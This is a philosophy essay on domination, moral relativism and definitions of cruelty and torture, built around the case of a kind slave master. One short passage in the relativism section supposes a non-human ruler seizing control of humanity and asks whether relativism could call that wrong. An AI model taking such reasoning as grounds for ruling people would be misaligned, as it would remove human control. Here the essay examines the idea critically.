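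Some republicans give probability a larger role. On the republican view described in *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024), people are unfree if they are at risk of arbitrary interference. This fits Laborde's examples of police officers and harassers. But a master who is certain never to interfere poses no such risk, so republicans who want to condemn him need Pettit's separate complaint about power.

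### Whether everyone is dominated

If goodwill does not protect against domination, it is hard to see how anyone could be free. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can overpower him alone, though any two could together. In the first version, one master is ready to attack and the other two refuse to join in. The slave is clearly dominated, since he is safe only as long as both keep refusing. In the second version, all three masters are benevolent. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he is safe only by their joint permission.

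He develops the argument with the example of a Dalit, a member of the group once called Untouchables, who takes water from a village well that the upper castes also use. The man is strong and carries a knife, so an attacker would need help. At first an angry Brahmin is looking for that help. Later everyone in the village rejects the caste system, and the man draws his water without thinking of danger. But only the villagers' moral convictions have changed, and according to Pettit, a powerful person's convictions cannot make anyone free.

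The same reasoning applies to everybody, since enough people acting together could overpower any individual, including a king. The state can't solve the problem, because it can protect a slave from her master only if it is stronger than he is, which makes it a possible master too. Pettit's solution is for the people to control the state. Simpson replies that a people strong enough to resist the state is also strong enough to dominate any one of its members.

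Kolodny (2023) develops the challenge in *The Pecking Order*. He calls republicans "possibilists" because, in his view, they object to the mere possibility of bad treatment. They also count the will of any person or group as a threat. He thinks these two commitments together make domination inescapable.

Lovett and Pettit answered Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), and Pettit's 2026 draft extends the answer to Kolodny. Pettit distinguishes what is possible for an existing agent from the possibility that an agent might come to exist. The kind master can lock up his slave tonight. A dozen of your neighbors might form a gang and lock you up, but no gang exists, so at present nobody dominates you. You should worry about the gang only in proportion to how likely it is to form.

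Even an unorganized crowd can dominate someone. In Pettit's example, you enter a café whose customers are hostile racists. If each of them knows that the others would back him up if he taunted you or told you to leave, they dominate you as a group. If they would all back each other up but don't know this about each other, they do not dominate you yet. Kolodny objects that such ignorance is hardly an external constraint and will probably not last. Pettit accepts that it may not last, but says this only makes future domination likely.

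This is a good answer to the charge that republicans object to mere possibilities. Power is an actual feature of the person who has it, and Kolodny himself recognizes that having power over someone is partly a matter of what one can do to them. But Simpson's village raises a problem for this answer. The villagers refrain from forming a gang because they no longer want to hurt anyone, so their goodwill keeps the Dalit free, yet the master's goodwill does not make his slave free. Pettit can reply that goodwill prevents a dominating agent from forming in the village, whereas in the household the agent already exists. That is a real difference, but it might not reassure a Dalit who wanted to know whether he could rely on his freedom. Simpson concludes that freedom depends partly on civic virtue, as republicans traditionally believed.

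Pettit gives a similar answer about the people who control the state. He sees them as a team whose plans the constitution sets in advance, such as voting officials out or taking them to court, rather than as a single agent that can make whatever plans it likes. They are like drivers who follow the rules of the road, who act together to avoid collisions but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. The comparison is less reassuring about elections, since voters can choose a party that promises to persecute somebody. Pettit relies on constitutional limits to stop such a party once it is in office, so the protection depends on how well those limits work.

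None of these difficulties applies to the kind master. He is one man who already exists, knows about his power and will have the law's backing if he uses it. Republicans can still explain how his slave is dominated, even if they cannot explain how everyone could be free of domination.

### Kolodny's alternative: a claim against inferiority

Another way to avoid the conclusion that everyone is dominated is to count power as domination only if it comes from social structure. Icardi defends a version of this view, which she takes from Dorothea Gädeke. A mugger who finds you alone in a park has power over you until someone else turns up. Gädeke calls the mugger's power domination only if it also comes from social structure, as it does when he is a man, his victim is a woman, and their society's norms give men power over women. The kind master's power also counts as domination, because the law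 creates it.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that Gädeke's view is no longer a theory about power to interfere. She objects to the mugger's power only when it expresses a difference in status, so Kolodny thinks her real objection is to the difference in status. He thinks republicans have combined two separate complaints, one about invasion of a person's body or property and the other about social hierarchy.

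His own theory is that everyone has a claim against subordination, which means standing below another person in a social hierarchy. A hierarchy can consist of differences in power, authority or what he calls regard, which includes respect, courtesy and other people's willingness to serve one's interests. These differences can exist without anyone having power to interfere. He imagines a society where the announced punishment for assaulting a white person is more severe than the one for assaulting a black person, although both deter equally well. Black people there are as safe as white people, but the law still treats them as inferiors.

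Many differences in power are unobjectionable, which Kolodny explains by what he calls tempering factors. As Icardi describes them, a difference matters less if it lasts only for a single encounter, if it is confined to one setting (as with flight attendants and passengers), if it covers only certain commands (as with teachers and students) or if the weaker person can easily leave. It also matters less if the two people are equals in some other relationship, as when your boss is also your friend. The kind master's slave has none of these protections, because his power over her is lifelong and covers everything she does, she can't leave, and they aren't equals in any other relationship.

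Kolodny adds further factors for states, which nobody can easily leave. According to *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023), these include an impersonal justification for the hierarchy, officials with no more discretion than that justification requires, and an equal opportunity for everyone to influence how officials use their power. Sharp mentions the objection that slaves who could vote with a million others for their next master would still be slaves. He thinks it oversimplifies Kolodny's theory, because equal influence is meant to work together with the other factors, and an elected master would still lack an impersonal justification and have far too much discretion.

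Kolodny's main argument for his theory is that it explains many moral convictions that other theories cannot. Wilson (2024), reviewing the book, gives the example of an ideal state that meets everyone's needs and uses force only in ways that violate nobody's rights. Many people think such a state would still need to justify itself to its subjects. Kolodny says this is because some people in the state rule over others. A familiar weakness of this argument is that someone who finds nothing wrong with ideal rulers can give up the conviction instead of accepting the explanation. Sharp also objects that Kolodny never says why inferiority is objectionable in itself. People's claims to have their lives improved rest on an interest in living well, but Kolodny does not name a corresponding interest for claims against inferiority.

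### Whether the slave has to notice

Pettit thinks his theory and Kolodny's differ most over cases like the kind master's. On Kolodny's account, he says, greater power does not by itself make anyone inferior. The stronger person must exercise or endorse it, or the weaker person must submit to it, and Pettit believes the weaker person has to be aware of this. His example is the marriage of Torvald and Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over his wife. If Torvald is entirely goodwilled towards Nora and perhaps even regrets his power, Pettit says, Kolodny's theory implies that her problem is solved, whereas on Pettit's own theory she needs a change in the law.

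This is partly accurate. Wilson confirms that Kolodny considers it essential whether people are disposed to endorse their power, and Icardi says that Kolodny does not regard the gentle giant as anyone's superior. But the passages of *The Pecking Order* that Pettit quotes do not say that the weaker person must notice. One way to endorse power is to welcome it, which a master can do in private. *Hierarchy and Anarchy* (Valliere 2025) gives a further reason for doubt. Citing Kolodny's book, it argues that people who discovered a relation of inferiority that nobody had recognized would, at least sometimes, still complain about the time before they discovered it.

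Pettit also says that the master can end the subordination by refusing to exercise or endorse his power, and the slave can end it by refusing to submit. He objects that this makes slaves partly to blame for their own inferiority. But by his own account of the theory, exercise, endorsement and submission are each enough for subordination. If so, neither person can end it alone, because a slave who defies a master who enjoys owning her is still his inferior, and so is one who submits to a master who hates owning her. Even if the slave could end it, it would not follow that she was to blame for failing to, just as a person with a claim not to be robbed is not at fault for leaving a window open.

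The contented woman probably counts as subordinate on this theory. Kolodny's list of ways to submit includes feeling grateful to someone for not using his power, and a slave who appreciates her master's kindness is likely to feel that. She would fall outside the list only if her owner took no satisfaction in his position and she neither feared him nor felt grateful to him. Even then she might be inferior to free people in general, since in a slave society they have more power and receive more respect than she does. Similarly, Torvald's goodwill would not give Nora a man's legal standing. Pettit's example therefore shows less than he thinks, because a theory that excuses the husband can still imply that the law is wrong.

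Pettit is right about another difference, which concerns who can hold the objectionable power. On his view any agent can dominate people, including a company or a state. Kolodny writes that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to each other, so the state can't be anyone's superior, though the officials who run it can. (This restriction becomes important if the master is not human at all.)

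It is hard to tell from slavery which theory is better, because the slave is both under her master's power and below him in rank. The mugger in the park has power over a passer-by without outranking him, and the unequal punishments give some people a lower rank without putting them in anyone's power. Most people would object to both cases, so a theory that accounts for only one of them is incomplete.

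### What the master does wrong by doing nothing

Domination is a condition that someone is in, so even if it is bad, it may not be a wrong that anyone commits. The 2021 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination includes injustice in the basic idea. Domination is then unjust by definition, but anyone who doubts that the kind master's power is unjust can also doubt that it is domination. Pettit avoids this problem by defining domination as a kind of power without assuming that it is wrong, so he has to argue separately that such power is objectionable.

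Pettit does not think that every injustice has a culprit. When a new technology makes people's skills worthless, their poverty may leave them at the mercy of employers, although nobody intended it. He says they still have a complaint and should address it to the state, because the state could put things right. He warns against turning every complaint into an accusation, since the purpose of politics is to rebuild institutions rather than to find people to blame.

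On this approach, the woman's domination is bad, and the wrong is leaving her dominated when one could end it. If the master could free her by signing a paper, he wrongs her by not signing it, just as a man on a river bank wrongs someone drowning by not throwing a rope. If the law forbids him to free her, her complaint is against the lawmakers. If people live without a state, and the strong have power over the weak that nobody can change, there may be a great deal of domination without anyone acting wrongly.

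This explanation does too little to distinguish the master from everybody else. A rich neighbor who could easily buy the woman's freedom also leaves her dominated, but she seems to have a different complaint against her master. Republicans who follow Forst can explain the difference by treating non-domination as a limit on how people may relate to each other, one that only the master breaches. Kolodny can also explain it if the master endorses his position, since the neighbor does not endorse it. A master who could give up his title without losing anything, but keeps it year after year, would find it hard to show that he does not welcome it.

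## Relativist views: wrongness as relative to a moral framework

Pettit and Kolodny disagree about what is wrong with the kind master's position, but neither limits the objection to societies that already share it, whereas a moral relativist would. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, compares right and wrong to motion. A man asleep on a train is moving relative to the track and motionless relative to his seat, and there is no further question about whether he is really moving. Harman thinks that an act, similarly, is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, meaning a set of moral demands that a person has strong reasons to follow.

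### Three claims with one name

The Greek historian Herodotus tells how Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks what it would take for them to eat their dead fathers. They said no amount of money would be enough. He then asked some Callatians, a people from India who did eat their dead fathers, what it would take for them to burn the bodies instead, and they were just as horrified. People draw at least three conclusions from stories like this, and philosophers call all of them relativism.

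Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies differ deeply in their moral judgments. Metaethical relativism, which is moral relativism in the strict sense, is the claim that there is no single true morality. *Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines normative relativism as the claim that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people whose morality differs from one's own.

Anthropologists did much to spread these ideas. Ruth Benedict wrote in 1934 that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits", a line the philosopher James Rachels uses to open his textbook chapter *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, Melville Herskovits wrote the association's first statement on the subject in 1947, in response to a UNESCO survey for the United Nations commission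 on human rights. He warned against a declaration that merely expressed the values of Western Europe and America. The association later moved closer to the human rights movement, and in 1999 its members adopted a *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* that sets out the basis for its own involvement in human rights.

The descriptive claim does not entail the metaethical one. Rachels points out that some societies have believed the earth is flat, yet nobody concludes that there is no truth about its shape. The Greeks and the Callatians might likewise have disagreed about funerals because one side was mistaken.

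Relativism does not follow from disagreement, and the best modern relativists don't say that it does. Wong (2023) argues in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* that relativism is part of the best explanation of the most difficult moral disagreements. We can easily explain why people once thought the earth was flat, since they had seen only a small part of it. When two people think equally carefully about the same facts and still disagree about abortion, it is much harder to say what one of them has missed. A relativist can explain their disagreement by saying that neither has missed anything.

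Universalists, who believe in a single true morality, reply that many disagreements are not really about values. Early Arctic explorers reported that families there often killed newborn babies, especially girls. Rachels explains that mothers nursed each child for four years or more and could carry only one while traveling. He adds that so many hunters died young that, if girls had not been killed, the group would have had far more women than men to feed them. Families killed a baby only as a last resort, and childless couples often adopted one. Parents who valued children as much as anyone else might have done the same in those conditions.

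In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) gives the relativist's answer that differences in circumstances cannot explain disputes about eating animals, the moral status of a fetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. A universalist can still say that these questions are hard and that one side is right. Deciding between relativism and universalism requires comparing their explanations of such disputes, and a longer list of unfamiliar customs would not help much.

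The metaethical claim does not entail the normative one either. If every moral judgment is true only relative to a framework, so is the judgment that people should leave other societies alone, and a society of conquerors may have a framework that requires them to interfere. Rachels discusses the German invasion of Poland in 1939 and suggests a relativist could reply that a society's norms apply only within its borders, so German soldiers in Poland had to follow Polish norms. But this reply depends on a rule that visitors must respect local norms, and a relativist can't insist on that rule against a society that rejects it. The rule also wouldn't protect people whose own society enslaves them.

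People can oppose interference without being relativists. Someone can believe that another country's marriage laws are unjust but that invading it would make things worse. *Normative Cultural Relativism* (1998) argues that the plausible views called cultural relativism do not conflict with universalism. Harman illustrates how customs can matter to a universalist with the example of a driver who ought to keep left in England and right in France. Both duties follow from the principle that people should drive on the side that local law and custom prescribe.

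### Harman on whom a moral demand binds

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman argued that some moral judgments presuppose an agreement that the speaker shares with the person judged. If I tell you that it was wrong of you to break a promise, I assume that you too accept that people should keep their promises. In *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978), he gives a two-step argument for a view of this kind.

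Harman first claims that a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or fails to accept it only because she is ignorant of the facts, has not thought something through, or is irrational or confused. He thinks that a moral demand applies to someone only if she has a compelling reason to act on it, and that her reasons depend on what she would conclude by reasoning well from the aims and beliefs she already has. Laws, by contrast, can apply to people who have no reason to obey them, as a parking rule applies to every driver on the street.

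The second step is that some people reject a demand that binds others without being ignorant or irrational. Harman mentions the Hopi, who, as the philosopher Richard Brandt described them, did not accept as strong a demand against cruelty to animals as most Americans do. He also mentions professional criminals who have no qualms about killing for gain. If both steps are correct, the demand not to kill applies to most people but not to these criminals. (Harman calls this conclusion "normative moral relativism", but it has nothing to do with leaving other cultures alone.)

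Harman holds that a moral demand applies to one person and not another simply because it is rational for the first to accept it and not for the second. One might object that this difference must rest on a deeper moral principle that applies to everyone, such as the principle that people should live by the standards they accept. Harman answers that the difference rests only on what it is rational for each person to accept, and that the demand to be rational is not a moral demand.

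Most critics will reject the first step. William Frankena pointed out that they can distinguish the reasons that might move a person from the reasons that justify an act. A hired killer would then have a justifying reason not to kill, even if nothing he cares about could stop him. Harman replies that nobody has shown that "reason" has these two meanings, though he concedes that his own assumption may be impossible to prove. Many readers will be more confident that it is wrong of the killer to kill than of any theory of reasons, and they can treat his case as evidence against Harman's assumption.

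Harman's view also makes moral disagreement hard to understand. In one of his examples, Jack says that eating meat is wrong and Jill says that it isn't. Harman counts both statements as true, each relative to the speaker's own framework, much as "I am sick" can be true when Jack says it and false when Jill does. But Jack and Jill seem to be contradicting each other, unlike two people who are each talking about their own health. Harman answers that people who argue about right and wrong normally presuppose that they share a morality, and should stop talking this way if they find out that they don't. This describes many arguments between friends well, but it doesn't fit an abolitionist confronting a slave owner, because she may know that he does not share her morality and still mean to contradict him.

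### The beings from outer space

Harman's best-known example concerns intelligent beings from outer space who have no concern for human life. He thinks that we can call them enemies and resist them, but that it is odd to say it is wrong of them to harm us. Most people would agree that it is odd to accuse a tiger of wrongdoing. Harman thinks the beings' intelligence makes no difference if they have no reason to spare us.

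Harman later used a version of the example to find out which of his students were relativists. In this version, Martians land on Earth, no human weapon can hurt them, and they have no reason at all to refrain from harming people. Some students say at once that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm us. Others say it would be wrong, but change their minds when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group replies that they thought he meant no selfish reason, and they don't see how the Martians could lack a moral one.

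The third group has noticed that the story stipulates both that the Martians do not care about human beings and that they have no reason not to harm them. Anyone can accept the first, which is about the Martians' psychology, but the second is what relativists and their opponents disagree about. The example is therefore a good way to find out what people already believe, but it gives the third group no reason to become relativists.

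Harman's reasoning applies to ruling people as well as to harming them. Suppose a non-human ruler takes control of humanity and treats everyone well. For Harman, whether it is wrong of the ruler to take control depends on which moral demands it accepts. If it accepts a demand not to hurt people but none against controlling them, it would be wrong of the ruler to hurt them but not to rule them. People could still fight the ruler and call their situation bad. They could also say that any humans who helped it take power acted wrongly, provided those humans shared their morality.

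Many slave owners believed falsehoods about the people they owned, and some might have accepted a demand to free them if they had known better. Because Harman makes an exception for ignorance, he can say that the demand applied to those owners all along. He can't say this about a ruler that knows all the facts, reasons perfectly and still sees nothing wrong with ruling people. His theory therefore makes it easier to condemn a confused tyrant than one who knows exactly what he is doing, although most people think the second is more responsible for his actions.

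### Wong's limits on a true morality

The American philosopher David Wong defends a relativism that limits what a true morality can contain. He thinks there are many true moralities, but he does not think every society has one. Christopher Gowans describes this view in his review of Wong's 2006 book, *Natural Moralities*, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

On Wong's account, the functions of morality are to sustain cooperation and to help individuals flourish, and human nature limits how a morality can do this. People are persistently self-interested as well as altruistic, so an adequate morality must require them to return good for good. It must also support what he calls effective agency, the ability to form clear priorities and act on them with a reasonable chance of success. More than one morality can meet these requirements, so a tradition that puts family and community first and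 one that puts individual rights first could both be true moralities.

Wong's evidence includes moral ambivalence, the experience of losing some confidence in your own judgment when you see that someone reasonably disagrees with you. Gowans doubts that many people have this experience. He thinks Wong's stronger argument is that the facts about human nature rule out some moralities without singling out one. But universalists can accept those facts too, since a single principle may require different things in different places. Wong replies that groups also rank the same values differently, and that these rankings help make moral judgments true for their members.

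Most actual slavery fails Wong's requirements. A master who takes people's labor and gives them almost nothing does not return good for good, and one who terrorizes them damages their ability to plan their lives. The kind master is a harder case because he gives the woman a home and may even help her with her plans, so she could have a better chance of carrying them out than many free people do. A tradition that valued loyalty to a household above independence might still count as a true morality even if it accepted his position.

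Gowans argues that if the norms a group accepts help determine what is true for its members, it matters how the group came to accept them. Norms that result from coercion or oppression surely can't determine moral truth, and in a slave society the owners usually have most of the influence over the norms. Gowans says Wong is aware of this problem but needs to say more about it.

### Rorty on cruelty and humiliation

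Richard Rorty rejected the label "relativist", but he agreed with relativists that nobody can justify a morality from a neutral standpoint. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he borrowed from the political theorist Judith Shklar the idea that liberals are people who think cruelty is the worst thing we do. He did not think anyone could prove this to someone who disagreed, because any argument for it would need premises that only people who already hated cruelty would accept. He did not think this was a reason to hate cruelty any less, just as people can be loyal to their friends without an argument that would make a stranger loyal to them.

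Rorty was concerned with humiliation as well as physical pain. He thought torturers can destroy the beliefs and words a person uses to make sense of her own life. His main example comes from George Orwell's *1984*, in which the torturer O'Brien threatens Winston with rats until Winston begs him to use them on Julia, the woman he loves, instead. After that, Winston can no longer tell a story about himself in which he is the person he thought he was.

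Rorty's view therefore covers more than bodily pain, but humiliation in his sense is still something the victim experiences. The woman with the kind master has her own way of understanding her life, and he does nothing to destroy it. Rorty admired Vladimir Nabokov's novels for showing how easily people overlook the cruelty around them, so he would have had reason to look closely for humiliation in the master's house. If there was none, he would have had to object to something other than cruelty.

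### Criticism and reform

Rachels argues that cultural relativism has three unacceptable consequences: we could not criticize other societies, criticize our own, or call any change in a society's ideals progress. A woman in India who wondered whether the caste system was right would only have to check whether it matched her society's code. Martin Luther King Jr. could have asked Americans to live up to their ideals, but would have been mistaken by definition if he had challenged the ideals themselves. Rachels thinks slavery is wrong wherever it occurs, so he rejects the theory.

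These objections are very effective against the view that a society's code settles what is right in that society. They are less effective against Harman, who thinks that the moral demands on a person depend on what she herself accepts or would accept if she knew more. On his view, a woman who rejects the caste system is not wrong just because her neighbors support it. Wong can also criticize a society's code for failing to help people cooperate or flourish.

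The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that most relativists deny that criticism needs a non-relative foundation. A passenger can say how far a train has traveled from the station without believing in absolute motion, and a relativist can likewise say how far her country has come by the standards she holds now. Rachels could reply that someone who misses the old order can measure the same change by his standards and call it decline. The relativist has to admit this, and although she can reject his standards, she cannot say that he is wrong in a non-relative sense.

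Rachels proposes judging any culture's practices by whether they promote or hinder the welfare of the people they affect. He uses this standard to condemn excision, the cutting of girls' genitals, which causes lasting pain and sometimes death. Slavery as people actually practiced it also fails this standard, but whether the kind master's slavery fails it depends on whether freedom is part of welfare. People who reject relativism because slavery is wrong everywhere still need a reason to think slavery under a kind master is wrong.

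### A society that accepts contented servitude

Suppose that masters in some country own servants and treat them kindly, and that everyone there, including the servants, seems to approve. A relativist can first ask whether they really do. *Styles of Moral Relativism* discusses the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's point that outsiders often assume that a society agrees about a practice without showing that it does. Servants who praise the system in front of their master may complain about it after he leaves.

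If the approval is real, a relativist who hates servitude can still say it is unjust by her own standards. She can refuse to own anyone, shelter servants who leave, and try to change the masters' minds. On Harman's view, she can even say that the masters act wrongly if they are breaking a demand they accept, or would accept if they had no false beliefs about their servants.

Harman explicitly rejects the principle that if something would be wrong for him to do, it would be wrong for anyone else in a similar situation. So on his view, the relativist can say that it would be wrong of her to own a servant, but not that it is wrong of a well-informed master who accepts no demand against it.

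The servants' contentment does not directly affect this result. Harman would have to say the same about a master who made his servants miserable, if that master accepted no demand against cruelty and was neither ignorant nor irrational. Relativism therefore gives no special support to the view that suffering makes acts wrong. A relativist may belong to a society that holds that view, but if another society condemns kind masters, she can't tell its members that they are mistaken because nobody is suffering.

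## What makes an act cruel or inhumane, in philosophy and in law

Richard Rorty defines liberals as people who think cruelty is the worst thing we do, but whether a kind master can be cruel depends on the definition of cruelty. Some philosophers define it by the pain a person causes, some by the person's attitude to that pain, and others by the power one person has over another. Lawyers draw on similar ideas when they define torture, degrading treatment and slavery.

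Three characters help compare the definitions. A surgeon who has run out of anesthetic saws off a soldier's crushed leg to save his life. A jailer lets his prisoners go cold and hungry because he never thinks about them. A guard in a camp full of innocent people shares his bread with the inmates and never raises his voice.

### Pain and attitude

If cruelty is causing pain, the jailer is cruel and the guard isn't, which seems correct, but the surgeon is cruel too, which is absurd. Defining cruelty as causing unjustified pain excludes the surgeon. But then we have to decide whether the pain is justified before we can call the act cruel, so calling an act cruel can no longer explain why it is wrong.

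Tom Regan, an American philosopher who defended animal rights, points out in *The Case for Animal Rights* that dentists and doctors cause suffering without being cruel, so he looks at the agent's attitude. He calls cruelty sadistic when a person enjoys making someone suffer, and brutal when a person is unmoved by the suffering he causes and lacks the pity or mercy that would be appropriate. Regan (1980) acknowledges in *Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering* that he had overlooked brutal cruelty in earlier work.

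On this account, the jailer is brutally cruel and the guard is not cruel. The surgeon is not cruel either, provided he pities the soldier. If he suppresses his feelings to keep his hand steady, he lacks pity for the moment, but calm is presumably appropriate while he operates.

A person can have a cruel attitude even when nobody is suffering. J. J. C. Smart's deluded sadist, for example, delights in torments that exist only in his imagination. But the kind master's slave does not suffer, and he neither enjoys her suffering nor ignores it. An account of cruelty based on attitude therefore gives no reason to call him cruel.

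Regan did not think cruelty was what makes acts wrong. He argues that the case for stopping the Draize test, in which technicians drip a concentrated product into a rabbit's eye and measure the damage, doesn't depend on the testers being cruel. Kindness doesn't guarantee right action either. The course notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights* (2005) give his example of a racist who is kind only to people of his own race.

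Regan similarly wrote that the pain and loneliness of farm animals often make their treatment much worse, but that the fundamental wrong is the system that lets people view animals as resources. He would therefore object even to a farm where the animals lived pleasantly and died without pain. By the same reasoning, a kind slave owner would be doing wrong without being cruel. This argument depends on Regan's claim that animals and people have a value that does not come from their usefulness. A hedonist can reply to that claim in the same way as to Kant's similar one.

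### Power

Philip Hallie thought that both bloodshed and pain were superficial ways to understand cruelty. His *From Cruelty to Goodness* discusses a survivor's account of a forced march on which Nazi guards made the prisoners soil themselves. She wrote that the prisoners no longer felt human. Hallie argues that the deepest injury was to their dignity and caused no bodily pain. This is a good objection to understanding cruelty only as bodily pain. But humiliation is a form of mental distress, so the example does not show that cruelty can occur without suffering.

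Hallie came to his own definition of cruelty by reading Frederick Douglass, who attributed his slavery to the physical power that his owner and the white community had over him. Hallie concluded that cruelty is a relationship of unequal power in which the stronger party becomes the victimizer. His evidence was that cruelty tends to stop when victims gain strength. It diminished when Douglass learned to fight and to argue, and when Jews joined the French resistance. As a boy in Chicago, Hallie suffered less once he could defend himself.

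He therefore thought that the opposite of cruelty is freedom from the cruel relationship, not kindness. A kind overseer or camp guard can make the cruelty worse by reminding his victims that people can treat each other differently. Douglass wrote that a master's kindness "only gilded the chain".

Hallie's evidence supports the weaker conclusion that unequal power keeps cruelty going, not that cruelty is a kind of unequal power. The surgeon, for example, has complete power over the man strapped to his table but is not cruel. Hallie can answer that the surgeon doesn't victimize anyone, but then he needs to explain what victimizing is. According to the Kirkus review of his 1969 book *The Paradox of Cruelty*, he had defined cruelty there as "the infliction of ruin, whatever the motive". This definition covers the jailer and arguably the guard, who helps run a camp that ruins its inmates, but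 not a master who ruins nobody.

The kind guards in Hallie's essay also hand out bread to people the camp has already crushed. Hallie says the victim's point of view is authoritative because the victim feels the suffering, but the contented woman has never felt any. He adds that victims in long-lasting institutions may come to believe they are inferior, which hides the harm from them. That would give him grounds to doubt what she says about her life, though it is hard to doubt her while treating her point of view as authoritative.

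Hallie later revised his account of the opposite of cruelty after reading about Le Chambon, a French village of about 3,500 people who sheltered some 6,000 refugees from the Nazis, most of them Jewish children. He now thought that liberating a camp ends the cruelty, but that the opposite of cruelty is the kind of hospitality the villagers showed. This restores some of the importance he had earlier denied to kindness, although a master who wanted to be hospitable in this sense would presumably start by freeing his slave.

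Judith Shklar, the political theorist from whom Rorty borrowed, defined cruelty in her essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) as the deliberate infliction of physical pain, and secondarily emotional pain, by stronger people on weaker ones for some purpose of the stronger. The surgeon is not cruel by this definition, because he acts for the soldier's sake. The jailer is a borderline case. He doesn't set out to hurt anyone, but if he knows the cells are freezing and keeps the coal for himself, his neglect is close to deliberate. The guard and the kind master aren't cruel, because they inflict no pain.

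Shklar's definition fits ordinary usage better than Hallie's. If it is roughly correct, the kind master is not cruel, and people who object to him have to show that he does wrong in some other way.

### What torture does besides hurting

Pain seems to be the whole point of torture, and lawyers define it accordingly. Luban and Shue (2011), in *Mental Torture*, explain that the core of the definition in the United Nations Convention against Torture is "severe pain or suffering", whether physical or mental. The phrase refers to what the victim experiences, not to the technique that causes the experience or to its after-effects. Pain and suffering are also different things. A person who can't breathe suffers terribly without being in pain, so waterboarding, which is controlled suffocation, can be torture even if it doesn't hurt. (The definition has further conditions about the torturer's intention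 and the involvement of officials.)

Luban and Shue accuse the United States Congress of distorting this definition when it made torture a crime in 1994. Under the statute, mental suffering counts as torture only if it results from one of four listed techniques and the torturer specifically intends prolonged harm. They think Congress defined mental torture by a short list of causes and effects instead of by what the victim experiences, so that a jailer who drives a prisoner to despair through isolation may not be guilty of torture.

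Several philosophers think torture involves a further wrong. *What makes torture wrong, according to David Sussman?* (2010) quotes Sussman's 2004 argument that torture makes a victim collude against himself through his own emotions. The victim feels powerless and yet "actively complicit in his own violation". For example, a prisoner might want to protect his friend while his terror pushes him to give the friend's name. Luban and Shue similarly think the special evil of mental torture is the merciless attempt to break down and occupy the victim's personality.

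Neither account applies to the surgeon, because his patient wants to live and isn't betraying himself by screaming. The jailer's prisoners suffer, but he isn't trying to turn them against themselves. The guard is innocent too, unless he works with an interrogator and uses his kindness to get prisoners to talk.

A defender of the suffering view could reply that feeling complicit in one's own violation is an especially bad kind of suffering, and Sussman's account does describe an experience. But the torturer really is using the victim's emotions against him, so the victim's feeling is accurate. As Gardner and Shute argued about rape, a reasonable reaction of this kind is a response to a wrong, so it can't be the only thing that makes the act wrong.

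Sussman's account is also more informative than the familiar claim that torture violates human dignity. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) opposes torture but thinks unexplained appeals to the victim's dignity do not help the case against it. Someone who says torture is wrong because it violates dignity needs to explain what dignity is, and the same problem arises in court.

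### "Inhuman", "inhumane" and "degrading"

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and "inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". The European Court of Human Rights at first read these words as a scale of suffering, with degrading treatment at the bottom, inhuman treatment above it and torture at the top. Waldron (2010) argues in *Inhuman and Degrading Treatment* that the words describe different kinds of wrong.

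Waldron illustrates this with parents whose children the police or army have made to disappear. When the parents ask what happened, they get only callous answers. In early cases, judges found that the parents' anguish was severe enough to breach Article 3 and said little else. Waldron wants to know whether officials treated a mother as beneath contempt, which would be degrading, or ignored distress that any decent person would respond to, which would be inhuman.

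"Inhumane" is a milder word than "inhuman" and means lacking compassion, so a ban on inhumane treatment would forbid more than a ban on inhuman treatment does. Waldron thinks "inhuman" can describe either the person who acts or what the victim undergoes. In the first sense, treatment is inhuman if nobody with normal human sympathy could bring themselves to inflict it. Sadists are human and can inflict such treatment, so Waldron takes this as a claim about what people ought to be unable to do.

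In the second sense, treatment is inhuman if a person can't endure it and still think, speak, control himself and look after himself. Waldron suggests that treatment can also be inhuman because it ignores basic human needs, such as sleep, daylight, using a toilet and perhaps company. The indifferent jailer might treat a prisoner inhumanly in this way even if the prisoner was too numb to mind.

Degrading people means treating them as if they had a lower rank than they do. On Waldron's account of human dignity, everyone now has the high rank once reserved for nobles. He describes four ways of denying someone that rank: treating them as an animal, a mere tool, a small child, or evil incarnate. People usually feel humiliated by such treatment, but he thinks it can degrade them even if they don't. He agrees with an English judgment that doctors or nurses can degrade an unconscious patient if right-thinking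 bystanders would see the treatment as humiliating. He adds that treatment can be degrading even if the victim welcomes it.

If Waldron is right, someone could degrade the contented woman. A master who decides everything for her treats her like a child, however gently he does it. The kind master in the strictest version of the story leaves her alone, so he doesn't degrade her in this way. But the lawmakers may degrade her by letting people buy and sell her like a cow.

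A rival view defines inhuman treatment as gross degradation, whether or not the victim suffers. This explains why many people would call it inhuman for guards to put a sedated prisoner on a leash and parade him through the streets, though he feels nothing. But if "inhuman" just means "grossly degrading", the view has trouble explaining why it would be inhuman to keep a prisoner awake for a week while treating him courteously in every other way. The view also conflicts with how judges use the word.

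### Two slaps in a police station

The leading case on degrading treatment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015). The brothers Saïd and Mohamed Bouyid lived next to a police station in Brussels, and their family had been on bad terms with the officers for years. In December 2003, Saïd, who was 17, had forgotten his keys and was ringing the bell when a plain-clothes officer asked for his identity card. Saïd asked to see the officer's credentials first, and the officer took him to the station. Saïd said that when he protested, the officer slapped him in the face. Eleven weeks later, another officer questioned Mohamed about a quarrel. Mohamed said the officer told him not to lean on the desk and then slapped him.

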